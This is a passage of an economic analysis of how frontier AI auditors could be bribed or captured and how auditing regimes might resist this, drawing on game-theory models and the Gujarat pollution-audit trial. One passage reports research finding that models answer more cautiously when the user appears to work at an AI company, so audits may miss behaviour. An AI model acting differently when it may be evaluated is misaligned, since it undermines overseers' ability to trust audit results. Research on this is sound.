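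*Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) deals more directly with dishonest auditors. It proposes a system in which panels of auditors vote on whether "skills", add-ons for AI agents, are safe. Auditors each put down a deposit and lose part of it if they vote with the losing side. In a simulation with 15 honest and five malicious auditors, panels of five voted in each of 600 rounds. The honest auditors' deposits grew from 100 to about 189, while the malicious ones lost nearly all their deposits and reputation.

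This result assumes an honest majority. If all five votes on a panel carried equal weight, a developer could get its skill approved by bribing only three auditors, and the two honest auditors would lose part of their deposits for voting against it.

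## Few auditors, chosen by the company they audit

A developer facing a panel of five auditors would have to bribe three of them to win the vote, but one that hires its own auditor only has to find one willing to please it. The main models leave out the developer's choice of auditor. Lee and colleagues assign umpires to players at random. Bova describes AI companies as choosing among the available auditors, but the model simply matches each company with one.

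### Who plays which part

In the umpire model, two players share one umpire, and a cooperator protects itself by walking away from a corrupt umpire. Lee and colleagues give the example of an international company that decides not to open a store in a country known for corruption.

AI auditing divides these roles among different people.

| Part in the umpire model | Who plays it in AI auditing |
|---|---|
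| Player who may cooperate or defect | The developer |
| Partner whom a defector harms | The public, customers and other developers |
| Client who pays the umpire | Usually the developer; sometimes donors or taxpayers |
| Client who can leave | The developer |
| Player who pays to check the umpire | Nobody in particular |

Each developer also has its own auditor, so hiring an honest one doesn't protect it from its rivals. If a careless rival causes a disaster, a careful developer may suffer from the public reaction, but it could only have prevented this by choosing the rival's auditor. The public doesn't choose any developer's auditor, and people can't avoid the risk by not using the products, because an epidemic that a chatbot helped to cause could kill someone who has never used one.

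A developer looking for a lenient report most resembles a checking defector, who leaves honest umpires. Honesty recovers in the umpire model because checking cooperators, who leave corrupt ones, come to outnumber these players. The same comparison works with one developer per audit. Let $u$ be the share of developers that refuse corrupt auditors, $v$ the share that refuse honest ones, and $d$ the share that would pay a corrupt auditor a bribe $T$ on top of the fee $f$. Leaving aside the extra cost of a thorough audit, honest auditors earn more if

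$$f(u - v) > Td.$$

Suppose there are six developers, the audit fee is \$1 million and the bribe is worth \$400,000. If one developer offers bribes and refuses honest auditors, at least two of the others have to refuse corrupt auditors for honesty to pay better than corruption.

A developer will refuse a corrupt auditor only if someone rewards it for having an honest one. Brundage and colleagues expect that governments, business customers and insurers could do this by preferring developers with credible audits. But these buyers have little influence over a company that isn't trying to sell to them. Brundage and colleagues mention Safe Superintelligence, which doesn't prioritise business customers or even releasing products.

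Research on other industries supports the worry about companies choosing their own auditors. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares nine auditing systems, including those for aircraft safety and nuclear cybersecurity. Drawing on earlier studies, it describes auditors chosen by the audited company as "lenient for re-selection", whereas auditors appointed by a public body have to audit well to be chosen again. These are idealised types, and the paper adds that many publicly appointed auditors have conflicts of interest too, for instance because they also sell consulting.

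### Who leaves enforcement to others

At least four groups could benefit from AI oversight while leaving its costs to someone else.

Developers can do their own safety work without helping to pay for enforcement. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had proposed the idea in an essay, suggesting a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. If three companies paid for such a body, the others would benefit from any public trust it created without paying. US law largely prevents this problem among stockbrokers by making most of them join their regulator, but a voluntary AI body could not force companies to join.

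**Governments** can wait for other governments or for the companies to act. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It publishes some of its methods and findings, which other countries can use without contributing. The US administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Stan reports that the administration's task force agreed the December deadlines with the six companies that signed the White House accord, but the companies will hire the auditors.

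However, a government that declines to pay is free-riding only if it wants the enforcement and hopes that somebody else will provide it. A government might also decline because it thinks audits cost more than they are worth and so doesn't want the enforcement.

**Customers** can leave it to one another to check audit reports. Suppose an expert review costs \$20,000, and a false report would cost each of 1,000 customers \$5,000 on average. Together they stand to lose \$5 million, but none would gain by paying the full \$20,000 itself. A customer who did pay might still see only the redacted report.

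Auditors can skimp on their work and still benefit from the reputation that careful firms have built, because a clean report's value depends on people trusting auditors in general. Unlike bribery, skimping needs no arrangement with the developer, and it is hard to prove without agreed standards. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports that Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, says that giving an auditor a million documents is as useless as giving it none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. An auditor who only reads the documents can therefore look busy while learning little.

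### When there are only five auditors

Five organisations with lawyers, budgets and long-term plans are unlikely to copy whoever earns more, the way auditors in the models do. Lee and colleagues call social learning "inappropriate" for a single umpire, and five is much closer to one than to a large population. For five umpires, their formula gives a result in which all of them are honest about 63% of the time and nobody cooperates about 27% of the time. But these figures assume that umpires copy whoever earns more, so they shouldn't be read as a forecast for AI auditors.

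Chance also matters more in a small population. While nobody offers bribes, a corruptible newcomer's $1/N$ chance of taking over is 20% with five auditors and 2% with 50. Corruption isn't necessarily more frequent in the smaller group, because if every auditor is equally likely to try something new, 50 auditors produce ten times as many newcomers, each a tenth as likely to take over. But a takeover among five auditors happens more than ten times faster, so outsiders have less time to notice it.

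Auditors that plan ahead will think about future clients, which can make them more honest or less. Suppose an unfavourable report raises the chance of losing a client by $\ell$. A false favourable report keeps the client, but if someone exposes it, which happens with probability $q$, the auditor loses all $n$ of its clients. If the clients are equally valuable, honesty pays when

$$q > \frac{\ell}{n}.$$

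In the earlier example of a follow-up contract, $\ell$ is 40%. With one client, the auditor gains by being honest only if false reports come to light more than 40% of the time. With ten clients, the threshold falls to 4%, because the auditor could lose the other nine too. This assumes that clients would leave a disgraced auditor, and a developer that wants a lenient one might not.

Brundage and colleagues note that rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. Frontier AI has too few developers for most specialist auditors to have the ten clients needed to stay within the lower limit. Even an auditor that worked for all six signatories of the accord, was paid equally by each and had no other business would get 16.7% of its fees from each one, which exceeds both limits. Brundage and colleagues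 suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could also serve companies outside frontier AI.

A bad auditor would also be hard to replace. In early 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. In November, *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reported that there still weren't enough skilled people for a strong system such as one proposed in Massachusetts, and that training them could take longer than many expect. If a country had five equally large auditors and its regulator shut one down, the country would lose a fifth of its auditing capacity. An auditor that knows this may doubt that the regulator would ever do it.

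### What a small group makes easier

Small groups have advantages too. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Mancur Olson argued that a small group may provide a common good without any penalties, because one member can gain enough to pay for it alone. If the good is worth $V$ to the whole group and costs $C$, a member who receives a share $s$ of the benefit is better off paying the entire cost than going without whenever

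$$sV > C.$$

Suppose outside enforcement costs \$12 million a year and is worth \$120 million to the industry. Each of six equal developers would gain \$20 million from it, so any one of them could pay the full cost and still be \$8 million better off. With 50 developers, each would gain only \$2.4 million, and none would pay for it alone.

The six still have a free-rider problem, because each would rather gain \$20 million while someone else pays. Olson expected the largest member to pay more than its share, since it has the most to lose if nobody pays. Each developer would also count only its own benefits, so even a generous one would probably buy less enforcement than the public needs.

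Olson also pointed out that members of a small group notice when one of them stops contributing. If one of six companies stops paying for a shared auditor, the other five will know. Each auditor's decision also matters more when there are few auditors. One that refuses to sell clean reports removes a fifth of the options in a market of five, but only a fiftieth in a market of 50. And with six major audits a year at \$1 million each, an inspector could repeat them all for about \$6 million, which would be impractical in an industry with thousands of audits.

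Stein and colleagues found that public bodies tend to do more of the auditing in concentrated, high-risk industries. They reason that public bodies can't expand quickly and so are better suited to auditing a few companies than a large, scattered market. The pattern comes from nine cases, though, and the study didn't measure whether the audits worked.

These advantages depend on outsiders knowing which auditor did which work, because an auditor can't lose its reputation over a report that nobody knows it wrote. Brundage and colleagues found that developers sometimes don't name the outside organisations that tested their models, and that most testing contracts are confidential.

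### Shopping for a lenient auditor

Suppose there are five auditors, and each is honest with probability 0.9, independently of the others. A developer that gets one at random has a 10% chance of a corrupt auditor. A developer that can look around has a much better chance of finding one, because it only needs one of the five to be corrupt:

$$1 - 0.9^5 = 41\%.$$

If the developer is instead assigned two auditors at random and both have to approve its safety work, it escapes only if both are corrupt. The chance of that is $0.1 \times 0.1$, or 1%. The developer's chance of escaping is about 41 times as high when it can choose, even though the auditors are equally honest in both cases.

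More auditors make shopping easier.

| Number of auditors | Chance that at least one is corrupt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |

In the umpire model, by contrast, corruption becomes rarer as the number of umpires grows. Brundage and colleagues want a large and varied pool of auditors, which would add expertise and make it easier to replace a bad one. But if developers can choose freely, a larger pool also gives them more chances to find a lenient auditor. With five auditors, each would have to be honest with a probability of about 98% to bring a developer's chance of finding a lenient one back down to 10%.

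The 41% figure assumes that the developer can search for a corrupt auditor without being reported, but an honest auditor may report a bribe offer. Suppose the developer approaches the auditors one at a time, each honest auditor reports the offer half the time, and a report ends the search. The developer's chance of finding a corrupt auditor then falls to about 18%. If honest auditors always report offers, it falls to 10%, because the developer succeeds only if the first auditor it approaches is corrupt.

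A developer can find out which auditors are lenient without offering a bribe. It can ask for quotes, compare how much work each auditor proposes, read their earlier reports or commission a private trial audit. None of this gives an honest auditor anything to report. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms partly to discourage this kind of shopping, since a developer then has less room to favour an auditor that asks for less access.

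### When auditors fail together

The calculation so far also assumes that each auditor's honesty is independent of the others', which is doubtful in such a small field. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes close ties between evaluators and the companies they assess. One of the lead outside investigators of an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face is married to someone who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR has said that the appointment came after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR.

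METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges (2026) quotes this disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and argues that METR isn't independent enough to check Anthropic, partly because the company can withdraw METR's access. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and that people from the companies are well qualified to test models.

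These ties mean that one influence could affect several auditors at once, though they aren't evidence that anyone has been dishonest. A shared donor could have the same effect, as could a developer's decision to withhold its next model from anyone who criticises the current one.

A simple way to include this is to suppose that, with probability $\rho$, a single shared influence makes all five auditors honest or all five corrupt. Otherwise, they are independent as before. Each auditor still has a 10% chance of being corrupt, and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two of them.

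| Correlation ($\rho$) | A shopper can find a corrupt auditor | Two random auditors are both corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 1% |
| 0.25 | 33% | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

Correlation makes shopping less useful, because a developer that finds one honest auditor is more likely to find that the others are honest too. But it weakens the protection that a second auditor adds. At a correlation of 0.5, two randomly chosen auditors are more than five times as likely to both be corrupt as they would be if they were independent. With perfect correlation, the second auditor adds no protection.

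The second-highest level of assurance that Brundage and colleagues propose uses several auditors and assumes that at least one is honest and competent. The chance that three auditors are all corrupt is 0.1% if they are independent, but about 5% if the correlation between them is 0.5. An honest auditor must also be able to publish its disagreement, or the others can outvote it.

Honest auditors can also all make the same mistake. According to Krywko, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found that models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI company. If every auditor uses tests that a model can recognise, a second audit may repeat the first one's mistake.

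Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to that of internal risk teams and a right to publish their findings. This could make violations much harder to hide from them. But the evaluators would work every day with the people they are supposed to criticise, and the law professor Lilian Edwards told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". If every company adopted it, all the evaluators would face the same social pressure.

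### Do the models' conditions hold?

The models identified several conditions under which enforcement can last. AI auditing meets some of them in part.

| Condition in the models | AI auditing in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A fund that also fines non-funders | Partly: Illinois can charge large developers that don't pay its fee, but the money doesn't pay for auditors |
| Freedom to stay out | No: people can't opt out of the harm |
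| Withholding help from offenders | Partly: customers and insurers can refuse business, but have poor information |
| Players who copy mainly their neighbours | No: there are too few developers and auditors |
| Sharing the cost of punishing | Only through voluntary arrangements |
| Clients who leave corrupt enforcers | Not reliably: a developer may prefer to leave an honest one |

The Illinois fee comes closest to a lasting punishment fund. It also avoids the problem of getting started, because a legislature can create a fund by law, whereas the first funders in the models must bear a loss. But the fee does not make auditors independent of their clients.

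In the models, players who leave the game earn a safe income and escape the defectors. But a developer that stays out of the White House accord can keep building frontier AI, so its absence protects nobody. To leave the game as those players do, it would have to stop building frontier AI, and its staff would still face the risks from other developers' AI.

Developers could share the cost of punishing by inspecting one another. OpenAI and Anthropic have already assessed each other's models, and Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers do the same. Rivals have the necessary expertise and a good reason to look for faults. But two companies that regularly inspect each other can exchange lenient reports, which amounts to bribery without payment. They could instead exaggerate each other's faults to win customers, which would resemble the antisocial punishment seen in experiments.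 Nothing obliges a company to take part, so it could stop if it found the work too expensive.

Withholding help is more promising, at least for insurers. In the models, this kind of punishment lasts because refusing to help an offender saves the punisher money. A customer that refuses a cheap and useful AI system usually loses by refusing, but an insurer that refuses to cover a dangerous developer avoids paying the claims. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers have begun to exclude harms caused by AI from their cover. An insurer could make honest audits a condition of cover, and could lose its own money if the auditor lied. It would still need a way to tell an honest report from one the auditor was bribed to write, and to estimate the risk of disasters that have never happened.

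## One release decision with high stakes

Neither the Illinois Act nor the White House accord penalizes an auditor for a false report. Apart from lawsuits and general fraud laws, the auditor mainly risks losing future business if someone finds out. That threat can make bribes unprofitable when auditors and developers work together year after year. The threat may fail when a single release is worth more to the developer than the auditor will ever earn.

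### What an auditor loses when a bribe comes out

Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $m$ a year and expects to stay in business indefinitely. Its discount factor $\delta$ measures how much it values next year's money compared with this year's. At $\delta = 0.9$, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents now. Its future profits are then worth

$$V = \delta m + \delta^2 m + \delta^3 m + \dots = \frac{\delta m}{1-\delta}.$$

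An honest auditor ends with $m + V$. One that takes a bribe $T$ gets that as well, but with probability $q$ someone exposes the false report, and the auditor then pays a penalty $P$ and loses all its future business. On average it ends with $m + T + (1-q)V - qP$. Refusing the bribe therefore pays better if

$$T < q\,(P + V).$$

Take an auditor with a yearly profit of \$5 million and a discount factor of 0.9. Its future profits are worth \$45 million today. If false reports come to light 30% of the time and there is no penalty, it does better to refuse any bribe below \$13.5 million. (In the extension of Bova's model, a government payment that the auditor could lose played the part that future profit plays here.)

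Both the \$5 million profit and the 30% may be too high. An auditor that inspected six developers a year for \$1 million each, and kept a fifth of its fees as profit, would earn \$1.2 million and be safe only against bribes below about \$3.2 million. The 30% is also a guess. In financial auditing, Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal (2018) found that the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged the auditor in 93 of 533 cases of misreporting, or 17%. That isn't a direct estimate of $q$, because some of those auditors had done nothing wrong, which makes the figure too low for a corrupt auditor, and the sample leaves out misreporting that nobody discovered, which makes it too high. At 17%, the auditor with \$5 million in profit would be safe against bribes up to about \$7.9 million.

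### Pay, reputation and other clients

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed paying enforcers more than they could earn elsewhere, so that dismissal would cost them more than a bribe was worth. In the version of their model that Olken, in *Corruption Lecture*, teaches, an enforcer who gets caught also loses the bribe. The extra pay then has to be at least

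$$\frac{1-q}{q}\,T.$$

With a 30% chance of exposure, deterring a \$400,000 bribe takes about \$933,000 in extra pay, which honest enforcers must receive too. To recover the cost, Becker and Stigler suggested that new enforcers pay a deposit, receive the interest on it as additional salary, and get the deposit back as a pension when they retire. Anyone caught taking a bribe would forfeit it.

Aidt, in *Economic Analysis of Corruption*, notes that new enforcers may not be able to raise the money. Olken adds that an employer holding large deposits has a reason to dismiss people who have done nothing wrong. Ordinary employers spend a lot on monitoring their staff, although in theory they could monitor less and punish more. Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989), in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, think the most likely reasons are legal limits on penalty clauses and the damage harsh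 punishments do to morale.

A private firm has no employer to dismiss it, but its customers can leave. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when that is enough to make a firm deliver the quality it promised. They found that firms might still cheat even if every customer heard about it immediately and never bought from them again. If competition has pushed the price down to the cost of production, a firm makes no profit on future sales and so loses nothing by forgoing them. A firm has a financial reason to stay honest only if the price is high enough that the profits it would lose outweigh the one-time gain from cheating.

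A developer that bargains hard over audit fees may therefore end up with an auditor that is cheaper to bribe. Growth in the auditor's profit has the opposite effect, because the auditor has more to lose. If the profit in the \$5 million example grew by 5% a year, the auditor would be safe against bribes of up to about \$25.8 million. Spending that an auditor can't recover also helps. Klein and Leffler treat assets that lose their value when a firm loses its reputation as a kind of collateral. A secure facility built for inspecting frontier models might be an example, if nobody else would want it.

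A developer that hires an auditor differs from the customers in Klein and Leffler's model, who stop buying from a firm after it cheats them. A developer that buys a false favourable report gets what it wanted, so it may have little reason to drop an exposed auditor unless its own customers or insurers object.

DeAngelo (1981) applied this reasoning to accounting firms in *Auditor size and audit quality* and a companion paper. Simunic and Stein (1986) explain the argument in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*. The first audit of a new client costs more because the auditor has to learn how the company works. Competing auditors may bid below that cost and expect to earn the money back later. For example, an auditor might charge \$700,000 for a first audit that costs it \$1 million, and lose \$300,000 if the client leaves the next year. This possible loss gives the client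 some power over the auditor. But an auditor that lies for one client also risks what it expects to earn from all the others, so DeAngelo concluded that larger firms should be more independent.

Simunic and Stein object that nobody had shown auditors learn enough for this to matter. They also find the link between an auditor's size and its chance of discovering a problem vague. DeAngelo defined audit quality as the chance that an auditor discovers a violation and reports it. Having more clients to lose gives an auditor a good reason to report violations, but a weaker reason to be good at discovering them.

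There is some evidence that the fear of exposure can outweigh dependence on a client. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, studied 6,747 American companies audited by 499 local offices of the largest accounting firms. They looked at whether auditors issued "going concern" reports, which warn that a company may not survive the next year. Among 2,439 companies with losses or negative cash flow, those that mattered most to their auditor's local office were more likely to get such a warning. Reynolds and Francis think the offices were protecting their reputations and avoiding lawsuits. (Francis held a professorship named after KPMG, one of the firms, and sent the paper to regulators who were considering limits on auditors' other work.)

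This is encouraging, but those offices had 13.5 listed clients on average and belonged to firms with many more. The failures they feared were also easy to see. A company that collapses within months of a clean report embarrasses its auditor, whereas a dangerous AI model might never cause visible harm.

Evidence from Buenos Aires suggests that good pay needs monitoring to be effective. Olken describes a study by Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky of a crackdown on corruption in public hospitals in 1996. The prices hospitals paid for identical supplies fell by about 15% while monitoring was most intense, then rose by five percentage points when it relaxed. Paying purchasing officials more had a clear effect only in the second period, when prices fell about 2.5% further for every 10% that an official earned above the going rate elsewhere. Pay had no detectable effect across the whole period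 if changes in monitoring were ignored. Future profit likewise has no effect in the formula when $q$ is zero, because the two are multiplied.

Olken and Pande (2012), in *Corruption in Developing Countries*, likewise found strong evidence that corruption responds to incentives. They also found that the effects of anti-corruption policies often fade as officials find other ways to profit. An auditor that stopped accepting money might still accept a promise of future work.

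### What a developer could afford

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic said it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called such a delay "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). There seems to be no public estimate of the delay's cost. For scale, the company's stock market listing that month raised \$81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). That is 6,000 times the \$13.5 million bribe that the auditor in the example would refuse.

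A company's bank balance doesn't show what it loses by waiting, though. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, so a delay can leave a developer's market value intact. Investors might react differently if an auditor's bad report had forced the delay.

For a smaller company with yearly revenue of \$500 million (the threshold in the Illinois Act), the auditor's price of \$13.5 million is about ten days' revenue. If each week of delay cost the company half a week's revenue, a three-week delay would cost \$14.4 million, more than that price.

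The developer would also suffer if the bribe came out. Let $G$ be what it gains from a false report and $D$ what it loses on exposure. It can offer at most $G - qD$, and the auditor needs at least $q(P+V)$, so they can strike a deal only if

$$G > q\,(P + V + D).$$

Suppose an honest report would cost the developer \$100 million in delays. If $q$ is 30% and the auditor stands to lose \$45 million of future profit, exposure would have to cost the developer more than \$288 million to rule out a deal. The Illinois fine for a first violation is at most \$1 million, so most of the loss would have to come from customers, lawsuits or prosecutors.

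### What makes the threat fail

The threat of losing future business depends on how soon exposure comes and how much business the auditor expects to have left. The table changes one assumption at a time in the \$13.5 million example.

| Assumption | The auditor refuses bribes up to |
|---|---|
| Original example | \$13.5 million |
| Exposure comes five years later | \$8.0 million |
| Each year there is a 10% chance that something else ends the business | \$6.4 million |
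| The auditor expects to close after three more years | \$3.7 million |
| Only a disaster with a 1% chance would expose the report | \$0.45 million |

*Late exposure* weakens the threat because the auditor keeps earning in the meantime and cares less about distant losses. The last row is more worrying. A model with a serious flaw may cause no disaster, either because nobody exploits the flaw or because the company quietly fixes it. If people would re-examine the report only after a disaster, and the chance of a disaster is 1%, the threat deters the auditor only from taking bribes below \$450,000. The follow-up contract in the earlier example was worth almost that much.

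Very large harms create another difficulty, because an auditor can't lose more than it has. Lawyers call a wrongdoer "judgment-proof" if it can't pay what a court would order. If the auditor in the example has \$10 million in assets, a penalty of \$1 billion affects it no more than a penalty of \$10 million. If it could pay the full \$1 billion, it would refuse bribes up to \$313.5 million, but because it can't, the limit is \$16.5 million. Even very large auditors can have this problem. Reynolds and Francis calculated that a lawsuit over a 10% fall in the value of General Motors would have claimed more than any of the five biggest accounting firms earned worldwide in a year.

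A large enough catastrophe could also destroy the courts, clients and regulators that would have punished the auditor. The auditor would still have a selfish reason to prevent it, since it would lose its own business and perhaps its staff. But it would weigh the bribe only against those losses, not the harm to everyone else. If it also believes that another developer will probably cause the same disaster anyway, honesty does less to protect its future and the bribe becomes more attractive.

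The threat also fails when the auditor knows that it is on its last job. Klein and Leffler show how this problem can spread to earlier periods. A firm in its last year has no future sales to lose, so it cheats. Customers foresee this and refuse to pay for quality that year, so the firm has nothing to lose by cheating the year before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year. This argument depends on customers knowing a date after which the firm won't exist. If they know only that it will close some day, the prospect of future profit can still keep it honest.

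Legally required audits probably wouldn't unravel completely, because developers have to buy an audit whether or not anyone trusts it. The auditor would still have future profits to protect until its final year, though they would shrink each year. An individual employee may reach the last round much sooner than the firm does, since someone who has already decided to leave the profession has little to fear from a ruined reputation in it.

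A penalty that comes after the last round can still work. In Fehr and Gächter's Zurich experiment, students who stayed in the same group contributed far more in the final period when the others could fine them afterwards. Holding an auditor's deposit until some years after the auditor closes would extend the threat in the same way.

### Is an AI audit played only once?

The release of an exceptionally powerful model looks like a game that the auditor and the developer play once. If it were, the auditor would have no future business to protect, so the condition for refusing a bribe would reduce to $T < qP$. Without a penalty, any bribe would be worth taking.

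But AI audits are repeated. Illinois will require one every year, developers release and update models often, and an auditor can work for several developers. Brundage and colleagues want more frequent checks, with periodic in-depth assessments, extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and continuous automated monitoring. An auditor that takes a bribe for a favorable report this year could lose many later jobs.

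The rounds aren't equally valuable, though. Most audits might at worst lead to a small fine or extra paperwork, while one might delay a product that the company's future depends on. Suppose a developer would pay \$1 million for a clean report in 19 years out of 20, and \$50 million in the other. The average is \$3.45 million, far below the \$13.5 million limit, but the auditor would still sell the report that matters most. Its honest record over the other 19 years would be poor evidence of what it would do for \$50 million.

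The prospect of a large bribe can make an auditor more honest for a while. Olken describes research by Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar on a public employment programme in India, where officials stole less from one type of project when they could expect to steal more from another, because they had a more valuable position to protect. If the auditor in the example were sure of a \$50 million offer next year, it would refuse bribes up to about \$23.4 million this year so that it would still be in business to accept the larger one.

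Repetition also helps the people who pay bribes. Courts don't enforce corrupt contracts, as Aidt points out, so in a single encounter an auditor has no reason to believe a developer that promises to pay later. A developer that will need another clean report next year has a reason to keep its word. Repetition also means that the hope of future work can influence an auditor without any explicit agreement.

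The results from earlier models therefore carry over to different degrees.

| Result | Played once | Repeated, with one round worth far more |
|---|---|---|
| Future business deters bribes | No | Yes in ordinary rounds; perhaps not in the valuable one |
| Penalties deter bribes | Yes, up to what the auditor can pay | Yes, if large enough for the valuable round |
| Promised future work can act as a bribe | No | Yes |
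| It pays to leave enforcement to others | Yes | Usually, but someone with a lot at stake may pay alone |
| Auditors copy those who earn more | No, there is no later round | Yes, but mostly from ordinary rounds |
| Honesty can return after corruption | No | Yes, but perhaps after the harm |

The last row matters for the umpire model. Under narrow conditions in that model, a large group of umpires is honest most of the time, and clients eventually drive out corrupt ones. That is a good record if every round can do about the same amount of harm. It is much less reassuring if one release carries most of the danger, especially since the developer has the strongest reason to offer a bribe in that round. Clients may later abandon the corrupt auditor, but only after the harm has been done.

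Uneven stakes help enforcement in one way. Mancur Olson's argument about small groups applies best when one member gains a lot from acting, and a government that fears a particular release may gain enough from a second inspection to pay for it alone. But the government would have to know which release to worry about, and the developer will often know that first.

### Auditors who care about more than money

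Klein and Leffler assumed that managers "place no value on honesty per se". Many people who test AI models do seem to care about safety for its own sake, and some could earn more at a developer. Let $M$ be the amount of money that an auditor would give up to avoid signing a false report, even if nobody would ever find out. It then refuses a bribe if

$$T < M + q\,(P + V).$$

Since $M$ isn't multiplied by $q$, conscience is most useful when exposure is unlikely. If the chance of exposure is 1%, the auditor in the example would refuse only bribes below \$450,000 to protect its future profit. If it would also give up \$5 million to avoid lying, the limit rises to \$5.45 million. Unlike future profit, conscience may also grow with the stakes, because hiding a risk of mass deaths is worse than overlooking a missing document.

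Professional standing is less dependable, because an auditor loses it only if colleagues find out, and so it belongs inside the brackets with $V$. A nonprofit such as METR may have no profits to lose, but it could lose donors, staff and influence if it were exposed, and these can matter just as much to the people who run it.

An evaluator's mission can also give it a reason to soften a report. The evaluator may sincerely believe that its access to the next model will help prevent a disaster, and that a harsh report on this one would end that access. A developer could offer it earlier access, more computing power for tests or a promise to adopt one of its safety proposals. Staff who would find an offer of money insulting might accept such a favour and feel they had done the right thing. The favour still counts towards $T$ if the developer gives it in return for a positive finding.

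Auditors also differ in how strong their scruples are. Aidt's model of tax collection, for example, includes some officials who never take bribes and others who take them whenever it pays. A developer that chooses its own auditor can look for one with weaker scruples, and it has the most reason to do so before its most valuable release.

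## Ways to make auditors harder to bribe, and how they have performed

A developer can look for an auditor with weak scruples only if it chooses its own. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists took that choice away from some industrial plants, left it with others, and measured how honestly the auditors reported. The evidence for other safeguards is weaker, and for some it is mostly theoretical.

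### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996, Gujarat began to require its dirtier plants to hire auditors, who visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the state regulator. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off auditors that filed false reports (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). But a proper audit of a typical plant cost around 40,000 rupees (\$800), and plants reported paying 24,000 on average, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

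The trial covered 473 plants over two years. Duflo and colleagues left 240 of them under the old system and made four changes for the other 233:

- A random draw decided which auditor each plant had to use.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These were the back-checks.
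- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system. In the table, "just below" means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

| | Plant chose and paid its auditor | Assigned auditor, paid by the fund |
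|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings of airborne particles just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Auditors under the old system seem to have invented many of their figures, choosing ones that wouldn't attract attention. Fifteen firms worked under both systems in the second year. Firms that did so reported more violations at the plants assigned to them by random draw than at their plants under the old system, so the new system didn't simply attract more honest firms.

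About six months after the last audits, those plants' pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants, though the estimate falls by almost half if the most extreme readings are capped. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This is probably because honest reports changed behaviour where a serious penalty was likely to follow. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. An AI developer facing a fine of \$1 million might not change its behaviour in response to an honest report.

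Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each change contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of them. They designed it this way partly because the sample was too small to test the changes separately, and partly because they expected some to fail alone. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and also take a bribe. If plants could choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business even with back-checks. And random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking measurements.

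There is some evidence that accuracy pay helped. When it began, the pollution that assigned auditors reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, with no such jump under the old system. But the researchers didn't randomise its timing. The trial also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors.

### What would change for AI

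Back-checking, in which a second auditor repeats the first one's work, would be harder for AI models than for chimney emissions. Repeated samples from the same chimney with the same equipment should give similar numbers, but two honest AI auditors could disagree about whether a model gives dangerous help with a biological weapon. The developer may also have updated the model between their visits. A back-check would therefore need a frozen copy of the model and the original auditor's records.

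A back-check deters bribery only if the inspector can recognise a false report. Take the auditor from the earlier example, with \$45 million of future profit to lose, and suppose that only a back-check could expose it. If inspectors check 20% of audits and always recognise a false report, the auditor refuses bribes up to \$9 million. If they recognise only half, the limit falls to \$4.5 million. Checking every audit, which would be affordable with six large developers, would raise the limit to \$22.5 million even if inspectors still recognised only half of false reports.

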